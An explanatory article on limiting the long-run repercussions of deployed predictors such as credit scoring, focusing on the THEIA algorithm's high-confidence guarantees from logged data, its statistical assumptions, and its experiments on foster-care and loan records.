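# Limiting the long-run effects of deployed predictors: model-free bounds and model-based safe policies

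## Deployed predictors, their repercussions and two ways to limit them

Banks, hospitals, schools and social media companies use predictors, which are programs that estimate something unknown about a person from existing records, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan or which post a user will click. Acting on the estimate can change what happens to the person afterwards. A repercussion is a measurable later outcome for that person, such as a debt, a credit score or a stay in hospital. Two families of methods, both applied before a new predictor goes into use, aim to keep its repercussions within limits. One works directly from records of an earlier predictor's predictions and what followed them. The other models how people respond to predictions and uses that model to choose a predictor that looks safe.

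In 2006 and 2007, First Macro Bank in Manila used credit-scoring software to decide on small business loans. The median loan was 10,000 pesos (about $220), and loans were repayable over 13 weeks at an effective annual rate above 60%. The software scored each applicant's creditworthiness from 0 to 100, rejected everyone below 31 and approved everyone above 59. It decided the remaining applications by lottery, with a 60% chance of approval for scores of 31 to 45 and an 85% chance for scores of 46 to 59. Neither the applicants nor the loan officers knew about the lottery.

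*Microcredit in Theory and Practice* (Karlan and Zinman, 2011) followed up the 1,601 applicants in the middle range, on average 411 days after the decision. Approved applicants had 0.27 (31%) fewer paid employees than rejected applicants with the same odds of approval. They also ran 0.1 fewer businesses and reported slightly lower well-being, though both results are statistically weak (p-values of 0.09 and 0.08) and the survey reached only 70% of the applicants. However, more of them said they could raise money from family or friends in an emergency. About a quarter of the approved applicants never took out a loan, so these figures measure the effect of being approved, not of borrowing. That is the right effect for judging a predictor, because the predictor controls the approval.

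### Why accuracy does not show the effect

Developers usually test a predictor on held-out data, which are records they set aside during training. For a lender, the test compares predicted repayment with actual repayment. Even if a score ranked every applicant perfectly, the test would not measure how getting a loan affected applicants a year later, because it never compares a person who got a loan with a similar person who did not.

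Fairness measures computed from the same data have the same gap. A typical one compares false-alarm rates in two demographic groups, which again means checking predictions against known answers. *Beyond Prediction* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) introduces THEIA, a method that uses an earlier predictor's records to compute a guarantee about repercussions. The paper distinguishes static fairness measures, which anyone can compute on a validation set, from fairness of repercussions, which depends on what happens after deployment. Improving a static measure can even make the repercussions less fair. In the lending example in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018), a borrower who defaults ends up with a lower credit score. A rule that requires the bank to lend to two groups at equal rates can therefore lead to more loans for people who will probably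 default, and lower the average score in the group the rule was meant to help.

Checking the predictor's accuracy after deployment does not solve the problem either. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer end-stage patients, and keeps it for those with the best predicted survival. The predictor uses tumour growth and correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner. But these tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withdraws treatment from the patients who benefited from it. Their survival gets worse, which widens the gap between them and patients with slower-growing tumours, and the predictor separates survivors from non-survivors better than before.

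Van Amsterdam and colleagues analyse a simplified setting with one yes-or-no feature, in which doctors previously treated either everyone or no one. In that setting, the same rise in accuracy would be a good sign if the centre had previously treated no one. Someone who monitors only accuracy cannot tell the two situations apart.

Results from real deployments are just as mixed. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, cite a six-year randomised trial in which data-driven advising raised graduation rates at Georgia State University by 7 percentage points. They also cite an observational study suggesting that Wisconsin's early warning system for school dropout had little or no effect.

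### What the records leave out

R(1) is an applicant's repercussion if the bank approves the loan, and R(0) is the same applicant's repercussion if it refuses. The effect of the decision is the difference between them. The bank records only the repercussion of the decision it made. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. It is a missing-data problem in which collecting more of the same records never supplies the missing value for any applicant.

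The same problem arises when the bank wants to change its predictor. The earlier predictor, whose predictions and repercussions are on file, is called the logged predictor (β in the formulas), and the proposed replacement is called the candidate predictor (π). Running the candidate on old files produces its predictions but not their repercussions. For example, if the candidate would have approved an applicant who scored 40 and lost the draw, the file still shows only what happened in the year after that applicant was refused.

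The missing half then has to be estimated from other people, and Liu, Raji and colleagues set out the conditions under which this works. "Approved" must mean the same thing in the records as it will under the new predictor. One person's repercussion must not depend on decisions about others, which is doubtful when a loan to one corner shop takes customers from the next. Karlan and Zinman note that measuring such spillovers would have needed a larger sample and a different design. Past decisions must also not have depended on anything that affects the repercussion but is missing from the file, such as a loan officer's hunch about an applicant's character. First Macro Bank's draw met that last condition by design within each band of scores.

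The remaining condition, overlap, requires that every prediction the candidate might make about a person had a non-zero chance under the logged predictor. In symbols, if π(x, ŷ) is the probability that the candidate gives prediction ŷ to a person with features x, then β(x, ŷ) must be above zero wherever π(x, ŷ) is. A candidate that changed the approval odds only for scores between 31 and 59 would meet this condition. One that approved people scoring 25 would fail, because nobody with that score was ever approved, and so would one that rejected people scoring 70. Of the 2,158 applicants the software assessed, 557 (about a quarter) scored outside the lottery range.

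A classifier that gives every possible output some probability ensures overlap only if the deployed system draws its predictions at random from those probabilities. Weber and colleagues consider classifiers of this kind and regard overlap as trivially satisfied in their setting. Many lenders, courts and hospitals instead apply a fixed cutoff, and their records then hold no comparable case for anyone on whom the old and new predictors disagree. The predictions must also be recorded. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, a survey of research on predictions that influence what they predict, stress that without recorded predictions, and usually some randomness in them, it is often impossible to tell from data what the predictions caused.

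### Response models, and two other things called models

A lender whose records don't cover applicants scoring 25 can still assume that a repaid loan would raise their credit scores by one fixed amount and a default would lower them by another. This assumption is an example of a response model, which is an explicit account of how predictions or decisions change people, outcomes or later data. A response model can be assumed or fitted to data. Model-based methods use one to predict a candidate's effects, while model-free methods do not use one.

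THEIA is model-free, but it still relies on assumptions. It requires overlap, and the repercussion must depend on the person and the prediction, not on how the prediction was produced. Its guarantee applies to people like those in the records.

A response model can make predictions beyond what the records cover, but it may be misspecified, meaning wrong in ways that more data cannot fix. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish misspecification from statistical error, which shrinks as the number of records grows. In the basic lending model of Liu, Dean and colleagues, for example, a refusal has no effect, on average, on the applicant's score. They acknowledge that a denied credit application can lower a score a little, and Karlan and Zinman warn that a refusal may discourage people from seeking credit elsewhere. More records would not correct the model if its form excludes such effects.

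The vocabulary causes trouble here, because researchers use "model" for three different things.

| What "model" can refer to | What goes in | What comes out | In lending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor | a person's features | a prediction | the score that decides on the loan |
| Response model | a person's features and the prediction or decision | a later outcome | expected change in credit score after a loan |
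| Transition model | the current state and an action | the next state | next year's debts, given this year's debts and the decision |

Machine-learning papers mostly use "model" to mean the predictor. Weber and colleagues call the logged predictor the "behavior model" but describe their method as model-free, which is consistent because "model-free" refers to models of how people or states respond. Transition models come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. In that field, a decision rule is called a policy, and it maps what is known about a person or state to an action, possibly at random. A transition model is a response model for repeated decisions. A designer can apply it repeatedly to follow the effects over a whole horizon, the number of successive decisions that count. It is least confusing to reserve "model" for descriptions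 of how people or states respond and to call the classifier a predictor.

### What counts as safe

Papers on both sides promise "safe" or "acceptable" predictors, and they do not all mean the same standard.

The simplest standard is a fixed limit. A regulator might require that borrowers' average debt a year later stay below 40% of income, whatever it is today. Another standard requires only that the candidate do no worse than the current system. A candidate can meet either standard and fail the other. If average debt is now 30% of income, a candidate that would raise it to 38% meets the fixed limit but does worse than the current system. If average debt is now 45%, a candidate that would lower it to 43% does better than the current system but still exceeds the limit. THEIA can work with either standard because the user sets the threshold. In their experiments, Weber and colleagues set it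 to the average repercussion under the logged predictor.

The result of a comparison also depends on its baseline. Van Amsterdam and colleagues define harm relative to the treatment policy in force before deployment. Liu, Dean and colleagues call it active harm when a group's average credit score falls, and relative harm when the group does worse than it would under a lender that only maximised profit. A lending rule can therefore cause relative harm even if every group's average score rises.

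A third standard compares changes in users' preferences with changes that are trusted, so it doesn't require a definition of harm. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) list some changes they are prepared to trust, such as the drift in a user's tastes under random recommendations, and treat large departures from them as suspect. This is useful when people can't agree on what level of, say, political interest is harmful. The drawback, which Carroll and colleagues concede, is that the method also penalizes a recommender for harmless changes that nobody thought to list.

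### Guarantees and penalties

Once designers have chosen a standard, they can enforce it more or less strictly. Carroll and colleagues add weighted terms to the training objective so that it rewards both engagement and staying near the trusted changes. Rewarding the recommender for staying near them is equivalent to penalizing it for straying. A larger weight generally keeps the recommender closer, but no theorem bounds how far it can stray, and a large enough gain in engagement can outweigh the penalty.

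A high-confidence guarantee is a proof that the algorithm that picks the predictor has at most a probability δ of returning one that violates the stated limit. The user chooses δ in advance, for example 10%. Algorithms usually achieve this with an upper confidence bound. Because data give only an estimate of the average repercussion, the algorithm adds a margin large enough that the total falls below the true average in at most a share δ of repeated samples. It then compares this total, rather than the estimate, with the limit.

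The margin depends heavily on the amount of data. In the easiest case, someone has observed the relevant repercussions directly. Suppose each lies between 0 and 1, their average is 0.25 and the limit is 0.30. With 1,000 independent observations and δ at 10%, a standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality) adds about 0.03 to the average, and the predictor passes. With 100 observations it adds about 0.11, and the predictor fails with the same average. THEIA then returns "No Solution Found" instead of a predictor, which is an option a penalty does not offer.

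δ bounds the probability of breaking a limit on an average, so individual borrowers can still fare badly under a predictor that satisfies the limit. Refusing to return a predictor also counts as a success. If a lender ran the algorithm on 100 fresh sets of records and it returned a predictor only 8 times, all 8 could break the limit without contradicting a guarantee with δ = 10%. δ therefore does not bound the probability that a predictor breaks the limit given that the algorithm returned one.

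Model-based approaches can also offer proofs. Liu, Dean and colleagues prove, under a mild assumption, that a lender who simply maximises profit never lowers a group's average credit score. The result applies to borrowers only to the extent that their scores respond to loans as the model assumes.

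## THEIA: a guarantee computed from the records of an earlier predictor

THEIA, the algorithm of Weber and colleagues, began in 2022 as ELF (Enforcing Long-term Fairness), which set a floor for a beneficial later outcome, such as a savings rate. THEIA instead sets a ceiling for a harmful outcome, using nearly the same weighting, data split and proofs.

### The records and the requirement

THEIA needs four entries for each person: the features X, the correct label Y, the logged predictor's prediction Ŷ and the repercussion R. For a lender, X might be income and existing debts, Y whether the person repaid, Ŷ the prediction about repayment, and R whether the person fell behind on household bills in the following year. The lender must also know β(x, ŷ), the probability that the logged predictor gives prediction ŷ to a person with features x. Weber and colleagues treat β as known because they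 assume the organisation replacing the predictor also trained it.

The label Y can be harder to get. A bank never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid, so its own files lack Y for those applicants. The search for an accurate predictor uses Y, but the estimate of repercussions uses it only if the limit applies to a group defined by Y.

The user then states a limit:

g(θ) = E[R_π | c(X, Y)] − τ

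Here θ stands for the candidate's adjustable parameters, such as the weights of a neural network, and R_π is the repercussion when the candidate makes the prediction. The condition c selects a group of people, and τ is the threshold. The candidate meets the limit if g(θ) ≤ 0. A lender who wants at most 35% of applicants under 30 to fall behind on their bills would let c select the under-30s and set τ to 0.35.

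In symbols, the high-confidence guarantee is a requirement on the algorithm, a, which turns the records D into a predictor a(D):

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

A particular predictor either meets the limit or breaks it, so the probability in the guarantee comes from the random sample of records, which determines the predictor that the algorithm returns. In the lender's example, the 35% is a share of applicants, while a δ of 10% is the chance that the algorithm returns a predictor under which the true share is higher than 35%.

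Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, call algorithms that meet such a requirement Seldonian, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. They wanted an alternative to penalties. In one of their simulations, ordinary linear regression predicted the aptitude of 1,000 job applicants, half from each of two groups. Its average error differed between the groups by 0.67, on a scale from about −3 to 3, even though it did not use group membership. A penalty could shrink the gap, but the right weight depended on facts about the applicants that the user would not know, and half that weight left the gap well above the target. With a Seldonian algorithm, the user specifies the largest acceptable gap rather than a weight. On records of 43,303 university students, their version of linear regression kept the gap between its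 average errors for men and women within 0.05 grade points, with approximately 95% probability.

Unlike prediction errors, the candidate's repercussions cannot be computed from the file, so THEIA has to estimate them from those of the logged predictor.

### Reweighting one decision

First Macro Bank's lottery approved 85% of applicants with scores from 46 to 59. Suppose a candidate predictor would approve only half of them. Suppose also that the bank has 1,000 records from this band, in which 340 of the 850 approved applicants (40%) and 30 of the 150 refused applicants (20%) fell behind on their bills. The records contain a larger share of approvals than the candidate would produce, so each approved applicant should count for less and each refused applicant for more. Each record's importance weight is the candidate's probability of the recorded decision divided by the logged predictor's probability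 of it. That is 0.50/0.85, or about 0.59, for an approval and 0.50/0.15, or about 3.33, for a refusal. The 340 approved applicants who fell behind then count as 200 people, and the 30 refused ones count as 100. The estimate for the candidate is therefore 300 out of 1,000, or 30%, which is the average of 40% and 20%.

Weber and colleagues prove that the method works in general. Write C for the condition that selects the group. The expected value of the weighted repercussion is a sum over all combinations of features x, label y and prediction ŷ that can occur in the records:

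E[(π/β) × R_β | C] = Σ Pr(x, y | C) × β(x, ŷ) × [π(x, ŷ) / β(x, ŷ)] × E[R_β | x, y, ŷ]

The first two factors give the frequency of each combination, the third is the weight, and the last is the average repercussion for people with that combination under the logged predictor.

Using β(x, ŷ) as the second factor assumes that the logged predictor sampled each prediction with exactly the recorded probabilities, which depend only on the features. If loan officers could redraw the prediction for applicants they liked, the real probabilities would depend on something outside X, and the weights would be wrong.

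The two β terms then cancel. This step requires overlap, meaning that the logged predictor could have given every prediction the candidate can give. Without overlap, the sum leaves out the terms for predictions that only the candidate gives. When repercussions cannot be negative, these missing terms make the estimate too low, so the candidate looks safer than it is.

The last step replaces E[R_β | x, y, ŷ] with E[R_π | x, y, ŷ]. This assumes that a given prediction has the same consequences for a given person whichever predictor made it. The sum becomes

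Σ Pr(x, y | C) × π(x, ŷ) × E[R_π | x, y, ŷ] = E[R_π | C]

which is the quantity in the limit. The estimate is therefore unbiased, meaning that its average over repeated samples equals the true value. Nobody had to estimate E[R | x, y, ŷ], the part that a response model would describe. It passes through the calculation unchanged.

Weber and colleagues justify the last assumption by pointing out that it makes no difference to a user whether a neural network or a random forest chose a post. This argument is convincing when software acts on the prediction automatically, but less so when people do. Caseworkers who have learned to trust one tool may overrule its replacement more often, and the same prediction would then lead to different help for the same person. It is impossible to tell from the records whether this will happen, because they contain only the caseworkers' reactions to the old tool.

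The derivation also covers numerical predictions, such as a predicted grade, with probability densities in place of probabilities. Both predictors must then produce their numbers partly at random.

### From an estimate to an upper bound

THEIA subtracts τ from each weighted repercussion, which gives m separate estimates of g(θ), one for each record in the group. It then computes an upper bound on their true mean in one of two ways:

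Hoeffding: average + (b − a) × √(ln(1/δ) / (2m))

Student's t: average + t × s / √m

In the Hoeffding bound, a and b are the lowest and highest values an estimate can take. In the other bound, s is the standard deviation of the estimates, and t is the 1 − δ quantile of Student's t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom (about 1.28 for a large sample and δ = 10%).

The Hoeffding bound holds for any distribution with a known range, but weighting widens the range. In the lottery example, the repercussion is 0 or 1, but the weighted repercussion can be as high as 3.33. The margin for 1,000 records grows by the same factor, from 0.034 to 0.113. Added to the estimate of 0.30, this gives an upper bound of 0.413 on the candidate's average, so the candidate fails the limit of 0.35. The t bound uses the spread found in the records and adds only 0.024, so the candidate passes at 0.324. If the estimate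 stayed at 0.30, the candidate would need about 5,100 records to pass with the Hoeffding bound and about 240 with the t bound.

The t bound is exact only if the average of the estimates follows a normal distribution. With enough records it nearly does, but importance weights can make the number needed large. In the example, refused applicants who fell behind make up 3% of the records and contribute a third of the estimate. If the percentages in the example are the true ones, about 22% of samples of 50 records contain no such applicant. Those samples usually give too low an average and too small a spread, so the bound is too low as well. The probabilities add up to about a 19% chance that the t bound falls below the true average with 50 records, nearly twice the intended 10%. With 1,000 records the chance is between 11% and 12%.

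Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that use such approximate bounds quasi-Seldonian, and ask researchers to state the assumptions behind them. The tutorials of the Seldonian Toolkit, a software library for building these algorithms, apply the same label to anything based on Student's t. Weber and colleagues used the t bound in all their experiments, so the version of THEIA they tested is quasi-Seldonian by this definition.

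Weber and colleagues address the problem of large weights by noting that THEIA deals with a single decision per person, so the weights don't multiply as they do in sequences of decisions. They also argue that a candidate far from the logged predictor produces large weights, which widen the interval and make the candidate fail. With the t bound, this protection works only if records with large weights appear in the sample, and in the example with 50 records they often don't. The Hoeffding bound allows for large weights even when none appear in the sample. Weber and colleagues report no trouble from high variance in their experiments, even with little data.

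### The search and the held-out test

THEIA first divides the records into two parts. In the experiments, 60% went to a search for a good candidate and 40% to a final test of that candidate.

The search looks for the predictor with the lowest score. To score a candidate, THEIA first uses the search records to predict whether it would pass the final test. It reweights the repercussions, averages them and adds a margin twice as wide as the usual one, based on the number of records in the test part. If the result is at least a small amount below the limit, the score is the candidate's ordinary prediction loss. Otherwise, the score is the largest loss that any candidate has on the search records, plus the predicted upper bound on g. Candidates predicted to fail therefore score higher than nearly all of those predicted to pass, and their scores fall as they get closer to the limit. The search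 uses evolution strategies, which try random changes to a predictor's parameters and build on the ones that lower the score.

THEIA doubles the margin because the search compares many candidates on the same records, so the winner tends to be one whose repercussions look better in these records than they really are. Weber and colleagues say the factor of two is an empirical choice taken from earlier Seldonian algorithms. A poor choice of factor makes THEIA less useful but not less safe, since the search does not determine what THEIA returns.

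In the test, THEIA computes the upper bound for the winning candidate from the held-out records, this time with the normal margin. If the bound on g is at or below zero, THEIA returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found" without trying the second-best candidate.

Without the split, the guarantee would not hold. If 100 candidates all slightly exceeded the limit and each had an independent 10% chance of passing a test by luck, at least one would pass more than 99.99% of the time. An algorithm that picked from the passing candidates would then almost always return a bad one. Thomas and colleagues note that the failure probability can reach δ multiplied by the number of candidates (or 1, if that is smaller), and a neural network has an effectively unlimited number of possible settings. THEIA fixes its candidate before it uses the held-out records, so it tests only one candidate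 and δ still bounds the failure probability.

The same reasoning applies to people who use the algorithm. A lender who gets "No Solution Found" might shuffle the records, split them again and rerun. Each run gives a bad predictor another chance to pass, and after ten runs the failure probability could be as high as ten times δ. Loosening the limit after seeing the result causes a similar problem, because the guarantee covers one run with settings chosen in advance.

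No theory determines how large the two parts should be. Using more records for the test narrows the margin but leaves fewer for finding a candidate good enough to pass. UMass Amherst's *Safety Test*, a tutorial on a simple Seldonian regression, puts 40% of the data into the search and 60% into the test, the reverse of THEIA's proportions. It calls this choice arbitrary and the best split an open question.

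Anyone implementing THEIA with several limits at once will find that the paper's pseudocode runs the final test on all n records, while its proof covers only a test on the held-out records.

### The two theorems

The safety theorem states that Pr(g_j(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ_j for every limit j, where δ_j is the tolerance for that limit. It requires the conditions already described: correct probabilities for the logged predictor, overlap, repercussions that do not depend on which predictor made the prediction, independent records from the population where the new predictor will operate, and either a known range (for Hoeffding) or a normally distributed average (for Student's t).

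"No Solution Found" counts as meeting every limit, because Weber and colleagues define g as 0 for it, so THEIA fails only if it returns a candidate whose true g is above zero. THEIA returns a candidate only if its upper bound on g is at or below zero, so in every failure the true value lies above the bound. For a candidate fixed before the test, that happens with probability at most δ_j. This holds however the search found the candidate.

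An algorithm that always returned "No Solution Found" would satisfy the safety theorem perfectly, as Thomas and colleagues acknowledge. The consistency theorem rules this out for THEIA. As the number of records grows without limit, the probability that THEIA returns a predictor that meets the limit approaches 1. This needs three more conditions:

- Similar predictors have similar costs, apart from jumps at a manageable set of boundaries.
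- At least one available predictor is strictly inside the limit, by more than a small fixed amount.
- A predictor's average loss in the records approaches its true expected loss as the records accumulate.

Weber and colleagues call these conditions mild, and they are for most parametric classifiers. But the second can fail in practice. If few people in a group do well whatever the predictor outputs, no predictor meets a strict limit, and THEIA will return nothing however much data it gets.

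The proof also assumes that the search finds the candidate that minimizes its objective. Evolution strategies do not guarantee this for a neural network, so a real run could miss an acceptable predictor that it would eventually find under the theorem's assumptions. The theorem gives no rate, so a lender cannot use it to work out whether 5,000 records are enough or 500,000 are needed.

### Limits on gaps, spread and bad outcomes

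A limit on a group's average is the basic case. A bank might instead want the average repercussions of groups A and B to differ by at most ε:

g(θ) = |E[R_π | A] − E[R_π | B]| − ε

THEIA can estimate each average by reweighting, compute a lower and an upper bound for each, and combine these to bound the gap. Suppose the average for A lies between 0.20 and 0.30 and the average for B between 0.25 and 0.33. The gap can be no larger than 0.13, the distance from A's lower bound to B's upper bound. Giving each of the four bounds a quarter of δ keeps the total failure probability within δ but widens each margin. A predictor that harms both groups equally could still satisfy a limit on the gap alone, so a bank would normally also limit the averages.

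An average can hide a few very bad outcomes. Weber and colleagues point to existing methods that use another predictor's records to bound the variance, median and conditional value at risk of a candidate's repercussions. Conditional value at risk is the average among the worst-off, for example the 5% of borrowers whose debts grow most. THEIA could use such a bound in its final test without other changes to the algorithm. Weber and colleagues did not try this in their experiments, and it would probably require far more data, because only a small part of the records carries information about the worst 5%.

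Users can add a minimum accuracy in the same way. This limit needs no weights, since a candidate's accuracy can be computed directly from the labels.

### How much the guarantee promises

Since returning nothing counts as a success, the failure rate among the predictors THEIA returns can be as high as δ divided by the probability that it returns one. If no available predictor meets the limit, every predictor it returns is a failure, but it returns one with probability at most δ. A failure rate is therefore hard to interpret without the return rate.

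Returning no predictor satisfies the theorem, but it can also allow harm to continue, because the existing system may itself break the limit. Thomas and colleagues recommend the framework mainly for cases where an existing system can stay in place, and note that it may not suit applications that need a decision immediately. In the lottery example, 37% of all applicants fell behind on their bills under the logged predictor. With a limit of 35% and the Hoeffding bound, THEIA would reject a candidate with an estimated rate of 30%, and the bank would be left with the predictor whose rate was 37%.

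Small groups make this more likely, because every group with a limit must pass its own test. Weber and colleagues present this requirement as a safeguard against favouring groups with more data. It does protect against that, but it can also block a change that would have helped a group because there are too few records for that group to pass its test.

THEIA's experiments use two limits with δ = 0.1 each, so under the theorem each limit can fail with a probability of up to 10%. By the union bound, the guarantee that both hold is only 80%. Thomas and colleagues suggest writing both limits as a single constraint if the user wants them to hold together. A user could also halve each δ.

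THEIA's design gives a stronger guarantee than the theorem states. THEIA returns a candidate only if every bound passes. If the candidate breaks the limit for younger borrowers, THEIA can return it only when the bound for younger borrowers is wrong, which has probability at most 0.1 regardless of the other bound. The same is true of a candidate that breaks the limit for older borrowers, or both limits. The chance of returning a predictor that breaks either limit is therefore at most 0.1, so both limits hold with at least 90% probability. This argument requires the candidate to be fixed before the test, so it does not apply to every Seldonian algorithm.

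Taking the threshold from the data weakens the guarantee slightly, because the theorem treats τ as a fixed number. When a user sets τ to the logged predictor's average repercussion, as Weber and colleagues did, it has sampling error. In the lottery example, the standard error of the 37% is about 1.5 percentage points. A lender who wants a guarantee of doing no worse than the current predictor can bound the difference directly, by multiplying each repercussion by its weight minus one. The average of those products estimates the candidate's average repercussion minus the logged predictor's. Thomas and colleagues constrained a difference of this kind in simulations of insulin dosing for type 1 diabetes. Across 200 trials, their algorithm never switched to a dosing policy that made dangerously low blood sugar more common.

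*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) argues that Seldonian algorithms have another limitation, which is that they can certify the solutions they return but cannot regulate one that somebody else has trained. This is only partly true of THEIA. Its safety theorem holds for any candidate fixed before the test, so a bank could skip the search and use all its records to test a vendor's predictor. The bank would need to know how likely the vendor's predictor is to give each recorded prediction, and the vendor must not have trained on those records. The test provides no way to repair a predictor that fails.

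## How THEIA was tested on foster-care and loan data

Weber and colleagues tested THEIA on records of young people leaving foster care in the United States and on records of bank clients. The people and their features are real, but neither dataset includes the later effects of a predictor's output, so Weber and colleagues generated those effects with formulas.

### Predicting jobs after foster care

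The foster-care records come from the National Data Archive on Child Abuse and Neglect. The predictor uses five features, including race, education and work, to predict whether a person will have a full-time job after leaving care. In an earlier version of this experiment, reported in *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees*, Weber, Metevier and colleagues (2022) resampled the job labels so that employment depended on race as well as the other features, which made even the labels partly artificial.

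The logged predictor was a logistic regression, a simple classifier that gives each answer a probability. It predicted either a job (Ŷ = 1) or no job (Ŷ = 0) for each person, and a formula turned the prediction into a repercussion:

R = −[α × Ŷ + (1 − α) × Z]

Z is random noise from a normal distribution, with an average of 2 for White youth and 1 for Black youth. The minus sign makes smaller values better. The number α sets how much the prediction matters, and Weber and colleagues varied it from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. At α = 0.9, the setting they report in most detail, predicting a job improves a person's repercussion by 0.9, while White and Black youth with the same prediction differ by only 0.1 on average.

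The formula is based on the idea that young people predicted to find work are more likely to receive financial aid. To justify the racial difference, Weber and colleagues cite a 2020 finding by Raj Chetty and colleagues that financial outcomes in the United States differ by race even among people who start from similar conditions. This finding is a reason to let the noise differ by race, but it isn't evidence for the size of the prediction's effect or for the assumption that the effect is the same for everyone.

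THEIA had to keep the average repercussion for White youth, and separately for Black youth, no worse than under the logged predictor, with δ = 0.1 for each limit. A third constraint required at least 75% accuracy.

These limits are simpler than they look. Averaging the formula over a group gives

E[R_π] = −α × (share predicted to get a job) − (1 − α) × (average of Z)

No predictor can change Z, so when α is above zero, a candidate meets a group's limit if it predicts a job for at least as large a share of the group as the logged predictor did. Predicting a job for everyone would meet both limits, though it would probably fail the accuracy requirement. The task was still not trivial, because THEIA had to work from the records without the formula. But real aid helps some people more than others, so a realistic limit would also depend on who gets the favourable predictions.

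Weber and colleagues say they aim to benefit demographic groups about equally. The limits they used do not require this, because they compare each group only with its own past. A predictor that helped White youth a great deal and Black youth barely at all would satisfy both limits.

### Lending while the effects of loans change

The second experiment uses financial records of 250,000 people who applied for loans. The features include each client's age, income, debts, past late payments and number of dependents. The predictor estimates whether a client will be more than 90 days late on a payment, and the bank lends to those who probably won't be. The two limits, again with δ = 0.1 each, apply to a younger and an older group.

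The repercussion represents a client's financial well-being. Its formula is non-linear, because extra income helps people less the more they already have. It also includes noise whose average and spread depend on age, to represent things the bank cannot see, such as a secure job or relatives who can help. Weber and colleagues describe the formula only in words.

They also changed the effects of predictions between the logged predictor's deployment and THEIA's search for a replacement, to imitate a society in which loans no longer affect people as they used to. THEIA still met both limits whenever it returned a predictor. This is encouraging, but it does not extend the safety theorem to changing conditions. In 2022, Weber and colleagues wrote that the guarantee holds only if the world has not changed since the data were collected, and that this is a demanding condition for long-term effects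 because collecting the data can take years. The 2025 paper still lists changing effects as future work.

Weber and colleagues do not give the size or direction of the simulated change, so it is hard to tell how severe the test was. A safe candidate would stay safe if loans became slightly more helpful to everyone. But if loans became harmful to younger clients, a candidate that approved more of those clients could break the limit, and the old records would not show it.

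### Results against methods built for other constraints

Weber and colleagues compared THEIA with ordinary logistic regression and three kinds of fairness method. Fairlearn retrains a classifier repeatedly on reweighted data until it approximately satisfies a fairness constraint. Fairness Constraints limits how strongly a classifier's decisions are associated with group membership. The quasi-Seldonian algorithms of Thomas and colleagues use a held-out test, as THEIA does, but apply it to static fairness measures. Each method enforced the constraints studied in its original paper. For Fairlearn and the quasi-Seldonian algorithms, these were:

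| Constraint | What should be equal, or nearly equal, across groups | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | share of people with a favourable prediction | Fairlearn, quasi-Seldonian |
| Disparate impact | the same share, compared as a ratio | quasi-Seldonian |
| Equal opportunity | true-positive rate | quasi-Seldonian |
| Predictive equality | false-positive rate | quasi-Seldonian |
| Equalized odds | true-positive and false-positive rates | Fairlearn, quasi-Seldonian |

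Weber and colleagues ran 500 trials and checked each returned predictor on a larger dataset that the algorithms had not used for training. THEIA never returned a predictor that broke either limit, in either experiment. Every other method always broke one limit and met the other occasionally or never. In the 2022 version, the other methods always broke the limit for Black youth.

The other methods' failures are not surprising, because none of them received the repercussions or the limits. Suppose the logged predictor expected 60% of White youth and 40% of Black youth to find jobs. A classifier that predicted jobs for 50% of each group would satisfy demographic parity but break the limit for White youth. At 35% each, it would still satisfy demographic parity but break both limits. The comparison supports the claim that ordinary fairness constraints do not control later effects, but it does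 not show that THEIA is better than other methods designed to control them.

THEIA had no failures in these tests. If an algorithm returned a predictor in all 500 trials and none failed, its true failure rate would be below about 0.6% with 95% confidence, far below the permitted 10%. THEIA probably did this well because its search uses a doubled margin and so favours candidates well inside the limits, which means the final test rarely has to reject a bad one. The results are therefore weak evidence about how often the final test would let a bad candidate through. They are weaker still at small sample sizes, where THEIA usually returned nothing. If it returned only 25 predictors in 500 trials, seeing no failures would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 11% among returned predictors.

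The noise in the foster-care experiment also suited the t bound, because it was normally distributed and so produced few extreme values. Real debts or hospital costs often include a few very large values, which a small sample can easily miss. The Hoeffding bound could not be used for any α below 1, because normal noise has no minimum or maximum.

### How much data THEIA needed

In the foster-care experiment, THEIA returned a predictor in 90% of trials when it had 12.5% of the available data. It first returned one with 3.1% of the data according to the paper's main text, or about 1.5% according to a footnote. The 2022 version reports a 91% return rate with 4,096 people and no predictors with fewer than 1,000. If both versions drew on the same number of records, 12.5% is about 4,096 people, 3.1% is about 1,024 and 1.5% is about 512.

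THEIA needed a smaller share of the loan data. It began returning predictors with 0.1% of the records, or about 250 clients, and always returned one with 0.4%, or about 1,000. The t bound may be unreliable with so few records. With 250 clients, the final test uses 100, so at least one of the two age groups has 50 or fewer. In the lottery example, the t bound with 50 records was wrong nearly twice as often as intended. Weber and colleagues saw no failures at this size, but their simulated repercussions may have been easier to bound than real ones.

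THEIA's predictors lost little accuracy compared with the other methods. With little foster-care data, they were about 90% accurate, slightly below the others, and they caught up as the data grew. The gap was wider in 2022, when the earlier algorithm was 83% accurate with data from 1,000 people and the other methods were more than 90% accurate. In the loan experiment, THEIA matched or exceeded the other methods' accuracy.

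### Why THEIA abstains when predictions matter little

THEIA returned predictors less often as α approached zero. For example, suppose the logged predictor gives every Black youth a 50% chance of a job prediction, and a candidate raises this to 60%. At α = 0.9, the candidate improves the group's average repercussion by 0.09. If the estimate equals the true value, the t bound can confirm that the candidate is no worse than the logged predictor with about 70 test records from the group. At α = 0.1, the improvement is 0.01 and the noise is nine times larger, so the bound needs about 15,000 records.

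Weber and colleagues report that THEIA returned predictors for every α above zero once it had enough data. At α = 0, predictions have no effect, so every candidate has the same average repercussion as the logged predictor. No candidate is strictly inside the limit, so the consistency theorem does not apply.

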